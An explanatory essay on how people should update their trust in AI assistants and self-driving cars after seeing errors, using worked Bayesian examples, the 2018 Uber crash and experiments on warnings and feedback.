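Someone who gave up on an assistant over the car-wash answer in February 2026 is judging a model that its developer may since have replaced. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared eight pairs of successive releases from families of open chat models. Scores on trust benchmarks rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper recommends retesting each materially new release instead of relying on the old score, though it is a small case study and benchmark scores aren't the same as everyday reliability.

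A user can treat their own experience the same way. In the earlier mixture example, one user saw a failure on first use, which raised their estimate of the chance that the assistant was flawed to 72%. Another had 200 clean uses, which lowered theirs to almost zero. Suppose the developer then releases a new model, with a 50% chance that it is the same as the old one with respect to the flaw. If it isn't, the chance of a flaw is the original 5%. The first user should lower their estimate from 72% to 39%, and the second should raise theirs to about 2.5%. The expected failure rate falls from 3.65% to 2.0% for the first user and roughly doubles, from 0.10% to 0.22%, for the second.

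A new release is therefore a good reason to try the tool again, even for someone who was right to stop using it. If that person expects the tool to be right 82% of the time and the alternative is right 85% of the time, an improvement half as large as the average change in the audit would be enough to make the tool the better choice. But people who have stopped using the tool are the least likely to notice a new release.

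People who keep using a system may not adjust their trust either. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update had made a system worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that even an update that makes a system more accurate may introduce errors in cases where users had learned to rely on it, so that the person and the AI together do worse than before.

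Distrust of one AI product can also spread to others, and so last after people stop using that product. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. The effect was larger than the effect that seeing a human behave harmfully had on distrust of humans. Some spread is reasonable, because different companies' models share some errors. But someone who distrusts every AI will also avoid the models that have improved, and so won't see the evidence that would change their mind.

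### Errors that nobody notices

Hidden errors can sustain mistaken trust, just as visible ones can cause distrust. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, but its user notices half of its errors and counts the rest as successes. The tool will seem 90% reliable, and longer use will make the user more certain of that figure. If the alternative is right 85% of the time, the user will get five fewer correct answers per 100 questions for as long as they use the tool.

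Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered difficult questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much the students had come to rely on the model.

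When students saw the correct answer after each discussion, the model with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. Four wrong answers in a row did not lower trust, because the students couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. The questions were hard enough that people working without help got only 47% right, so the result may not apply to subjects that users know well.

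Reliance on the model was high from the start rather than built up through good experience, and it fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. Hidden errors are therefore a serious problem for new users, who begin by trusting the model and may see no reason to stop.

In the interviews reported in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that AI let them do more kept using it even after discovering serious failures. One was relying on a chatbot for an investor presentation, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. Another, a medical student, asked for investment advice and realised only after a long conversation that the chatbot had invented a key figure.

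The same person can trust an assistant too little on some questions and too much on others. A user who learns only from the errors they notice may stop asking questions whose answers they could easily have checked, while still trusting the assistant's answers to questions they can't check.

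## What a calibrated reaction looks like

Someone who has just seen a vivid AI error could drop a good system or keep trusting a bad one. The following steps reduce both risks.

1. Find out how many answers the error came from, and how it came to the person's attention.
2. Estimate the likelihood ratio by asking how likely the person would be to see such an error if the system were flawed, and how likely if it were sound.
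3. Decide how far the lesson extends, which could be to the same task, to related tasks or to everything the system does.
4. Multiply the earlier odds that the system is flawed by the likelihood ratio, and work out the new expected failure rate.
5. For each use, compare that rate with the threshold set by the stakes, or with the failure rate of whatever the person would use instead.
6. Test the system on new examples of the task it failed, checking the answers without acting on them.

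The likelihood ratio depends on the chance of seeing the error, which can be very different from the chance that the system makes it.

### A viral blunder

Suppose a chatbot's absurd answer spreads on social media. Jones and colleagues cite 2025 research that found more than 700 million people using ChatGPT every week. If each person had only one exchange a week, a sound chatbot that gave an absurd answer once in 10 million exchanges would still give about 70 a week. A flawed chatbot that gave them 50 times as often would give about 3,500.

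Suppose also that one absurd answer in 100 spreads widely. Over four weeks, an average of 2.8 absurd answers from the sound chatbot would spread, compared with 140 from the flawed one. The chance that at least one spreads is 94% for the sound chatbot and practically 100% for the flawed one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A user who thought there was a 5% chance that the chatbot was flawed should now raise that estimate to 5.3%. If the same answer had turned up in one of the user's own exchanges, the ratio would have been 50 and the estimate would have risen to 72%.

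The error rates are invented, but with enough users, even a sound version of any product would produce a few famous mistakes. In principle, the number of viral mistakes is more informative than the existence of one. A single viral mistake in four weeks would be evidence that the chatbot was sound, since the flawed one should have produced about 140. In practice, people lose interest in sharing such mistakes long before the 140th, so the number of posts is a poor measure too.

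The user can also ask their own assistant the viral question, but a wrong answer shows only that the assistant gets this question wrong. A better test is to write ten new requests on subjects the user asks about, each leaving an obvious requirement unstated.

### An error on the user's own first request

Suppose a user asks a new assistant to copy the dates from an email into a list, and it gets one wrong. Nobody picked this example for being funny, and it is the only answer the user has seen. In the earlier two-type mixture, with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, this error raises the chance that the assistant is flawed from 5% to 72%, and the expected failure rate from 0.35% to 3.65%.

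It matters that the request was routine. If the user had started with a trick question that sound assistants fail 30% of the time and flawed ones 60%, a failure would have raised the chance of a flaw only to 9.5%.

The user also has to decide whether the error is evidence of a problem with other tasks. Suppose they initially put the chance of a flaw that affects only work with documents at 2.5%, and the chance of one that affects everything at 2.5% too. The error raises each to 36%. The expected failure rate is then 3.65% for documents but about 1.9% for other tasks. If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant is worth using only when its failure rate is below a threshold of just under 2%. The user should therefore stop relying on it for documents but could continue using it for everything else, though only by a narrow margin.

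### What testing is worth

The user can revise the 72% estimate with further trials. Each clean trial lowers the odds of a flaw by about 5%, so 60 clean trials would lower them from 2.63 to 0.13, a probability of about 11%.

| Clean trials after the failure | Chance that the assistant is flawed | Expected failure rate | Chance that a flawed assistant gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 3.65% | 100% |
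| 20 | 49% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 30 | 37% | 1.9% | 21% |
| 60 | 11% | 0.66% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.18% | 0.6% |

With the 2% threshold, the user could start relying on the assistant for documents again after about 30 trials without a failure. If it fails any of 60 trials, they should give up on using it for documents, because the chance that it has a flaw is then at least 87%.

The value of the test depends on how much the user will need the assistant. Suppose they have 1,000 more documents to process, and a correct answer is worth $b$. Without a test, they should stop using the assistant, which gains them nothing. If they run 60 trials first, they have a 29% chance of seeing no failures, after which each use has an expected gain of about $0.66b$. The test is therefore worth about $194b$ on average, or roughly $3b$ per trial, so it is worth running if the effort of checking one answer is worth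 less than that to the user. For someone with only 50 documents left, the test is worth less than $10b$ in total and probably isn't worth running.

The trials have to be different requests of the same kind. Asking one question 60 times is closer to a single trial, as Wunderlich's repeated runs of the car-wash question showed.

A user with a good guess about the flaw can test for it much faster. Suppose they can write requests that a flawed assistant fails half the time and a sound one fails once in 100. Five clean trials then reduce the chance of a flaw from 72% to 8%, a larger drop than 60 routine trials produce. But if the guess is wrong and the flaw has nothing to do with those requests, the clean trials are no evidence against it.

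### The 2018 Uber death

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, which investigated the crash, the car was on an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. The calculation here again assumes three million miles for the whole fleet. For comparison, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles for all US traffic in 2018.

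The ranges in the table use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. After one event, the 95% range for the expected number of events is 0.025 to 5.6.

| Miles counted | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet (3 million, assumed) | 33 | 0.8–186 |
| The loop where the crash happened (560,000) | 179 | 4.5–995 |
| All US traffic, 2018 | 1.14 | |

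The fleet's total mileage is a fairer denominator than the loop's, because the loop would be singled out only because the death happened there. Uber was also testing on four other routes around Tempe and in four other cities, and a death in any of those places would have made the news. The cars were clearly more dangerous than human drivers if only the loop's mileage is counted, but with the fleet's total they could have been anywhere from slightly safer to over 160 times as dangerous.

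If the fleet had been as safe as human drivers, the chance of exactly one death in three million miles would have been about 3.3%. No death rate makes exactly one death more than 37% likely, so this outcome was at most about 11 times as likely if the cars were much more dangerous than human drivers as it was if they were equally safe. Someone who had thought there was a 5% chance that the cars were much more dangerous should have raised that estimate to 37% at most. Someone who had started at 50%, which was reasonable for an experimental system, could have raised it to as much as 92%.

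These figures are for cars with a human operator on board who was supposed to prevent such crashes. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Other operators may have prevented crashes, so the software alone may have been more dangerous than the fleet's record suggests.

The cause of the crash was much stronger evidence than the count. The NTSB found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off automatically when Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, that braking avoided the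 collision in 17.

A sound system would probably have avoided this crash, and every Uber car with the same software could have failed in the same way. That justified stopping the whole fleet until Uber had fixed the fault. The crash was much weaker evidence about other companies' software. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, but it didn't call for a permanent ban.

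Driverless cars now have a much longer record. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of the earlier miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

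Even this record provides little evidence about deaths alone. NHTSA estimates that the national rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, even zero deaths over that distance would rule out only death rates above roughly the human one. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer comes from crashes that injure people, which are much more common. That evidence is a good reason to trust Waymo's current cars on the roads they use, but it gives no reason to think that Arizona overreacted to a different company's software in 2018.

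### What the steps leave to judgement

Two careful people could follow the same steps and still disagree, because nobody publishes how often a sound assistant copies a date wrongly and each of them has to guess. In the example of the first request, the guess greatly changes the estimated chance of a flaw but has less effect on the expected failure rate.

| Assumed failure rate of a sound assistant | Chance of a flaw after the failure | Expected failure rate |
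|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% | 3.65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 4.8% |

It helps to check whether such a guess affects the decision before arguing about it. In every row, the user should keep relying on the assistant if a wrong answer does only 10 times as much harm as a right one does good, and should stop if it does 300 times as much. The guess can change the decision only when the ratio is between those two.

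Deciding how far the lesson extends is harder, because that depends on what caused the error. The NTSB had recordings from the car and access to its engineers, but a chatbot user has only the wrong answer and the chatbot's explanation of it, which may also be wrong. The best substitute is to test the chatbot on similar tasks, though someone still has to decide which tasks count as similar.

The stakes also depend on values, which no performance record can settle. A patient and a hospital manager may agree about how often screening software misses a tumour but disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are worth accepting to find one more tumour.

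### Whether statistics, feedback and warnings help

Few people will calculate likelihood ratios after a bad answer, so simpler methods may matter more in practice, such as stating the system's accuracy in advance. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that a decision aid was right 70% of the time, then asked them to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and did little better than chance on hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the aid on every hard display and ignore it on the easy ones.

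In one experiment, 162 students could ask for the aid's advice. They did so on 8% of easy displays and 30–40% of hard ones, depending on their training. They were right to ask more often on hard displays, but they still asked far too seldom. They got 61% of the hard displays right, and would have got 70% right by always following the aid. Showing them summaries of their results after each block of trials had no overall effect on how often they asked. In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues told some students that using the aid on hard displays was the best strategy. These students requested it on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

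The same experiments also show how students reacted to errors on easy tasks. Some students asked for advice on easy displays early on, where they could tell when the aid was wrong. Even those who had seen it give only wrong advice often kept using it for hard displays. Liang and colleagues think this was because the aid's stated accuracy had led students to expect errors. That is plausible, but every student was told the accuracy, so the experiments can't show how they would have reacted without knowing it.

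The wording of such a figure may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify tissue images with advice from a fictitious medical AI. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 images, all of the same type. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

| What students heard | Their error rate on the images the AI got wrong | Their estimate of the AI's error rate (true rate 16.7%) |
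|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 22% |

The students who were given no figure for the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice most often, yet they estimated most accurately how often it was wrong. Being given a figure seems to have improved decisions by making students more watchful, but it didn't make their beliefs more accurate. The difference between the two wordings of the figure could be due to chance. Only the group that heard "20% wrong" did clearly better than the group with no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

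General warnings had less consistent effects. In a second experiment with 198 people, a message that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate on the affected images from about 30% to 17%. When Vicente and Matute repeated this with 243 people, the rates were 35% without the message and 32% with it, which is no clear difference. People who worked without the AI had an error rate of only 4%. Since people could do this task well on their own, they lost almost nothing by ignoring the AI. The experiments therefore show whether a warning protects people from bad advice, but not whether it makes them reject good advice that they need.

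Jones and colleagues found that people still trusted a bad adviser too much after a warning and feedback. They told all 123 participants that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically, then showed them the right answer after each discussion. An adviser that had been wrong in all of the first four discussions still persuaded 61% of its participants on the fifth question, compared with 95% for an adviser that had always been right. Some of that 61% reflects the choice of a question participants were unsure about, on which about 40% would have switched by chance. But participants' opinions of the adviser had also changed too little. When they rated how often it was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, the adviser that had been wrong in the first four discussions got an average of 5.6, and the one that had been right got 3.0.

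Biswas and colleagues point out that feedback may fail to change a person's belief, change it too little, or change it without affecting what the person does. They suggest testing running summaries of performance, which would address the first two problems. If the students in the dot experiments believed the 70% figure, they had the third problem, and more statistics would probably not have helped them. Frequent feedback can work when each answer has a clear result, as it did for most participants in *Learning to Trust*.

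Information about where a system fails may be more useful than an overall figure. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research from 2003 in which feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid both over-relying on it and abandoning it. The tissue experiments would be a good setting for testing this again, because all ten of the AI's errors were on one type of image. Participants who knew which type could have ignored the AI's advice on those images and followed it on the rest.
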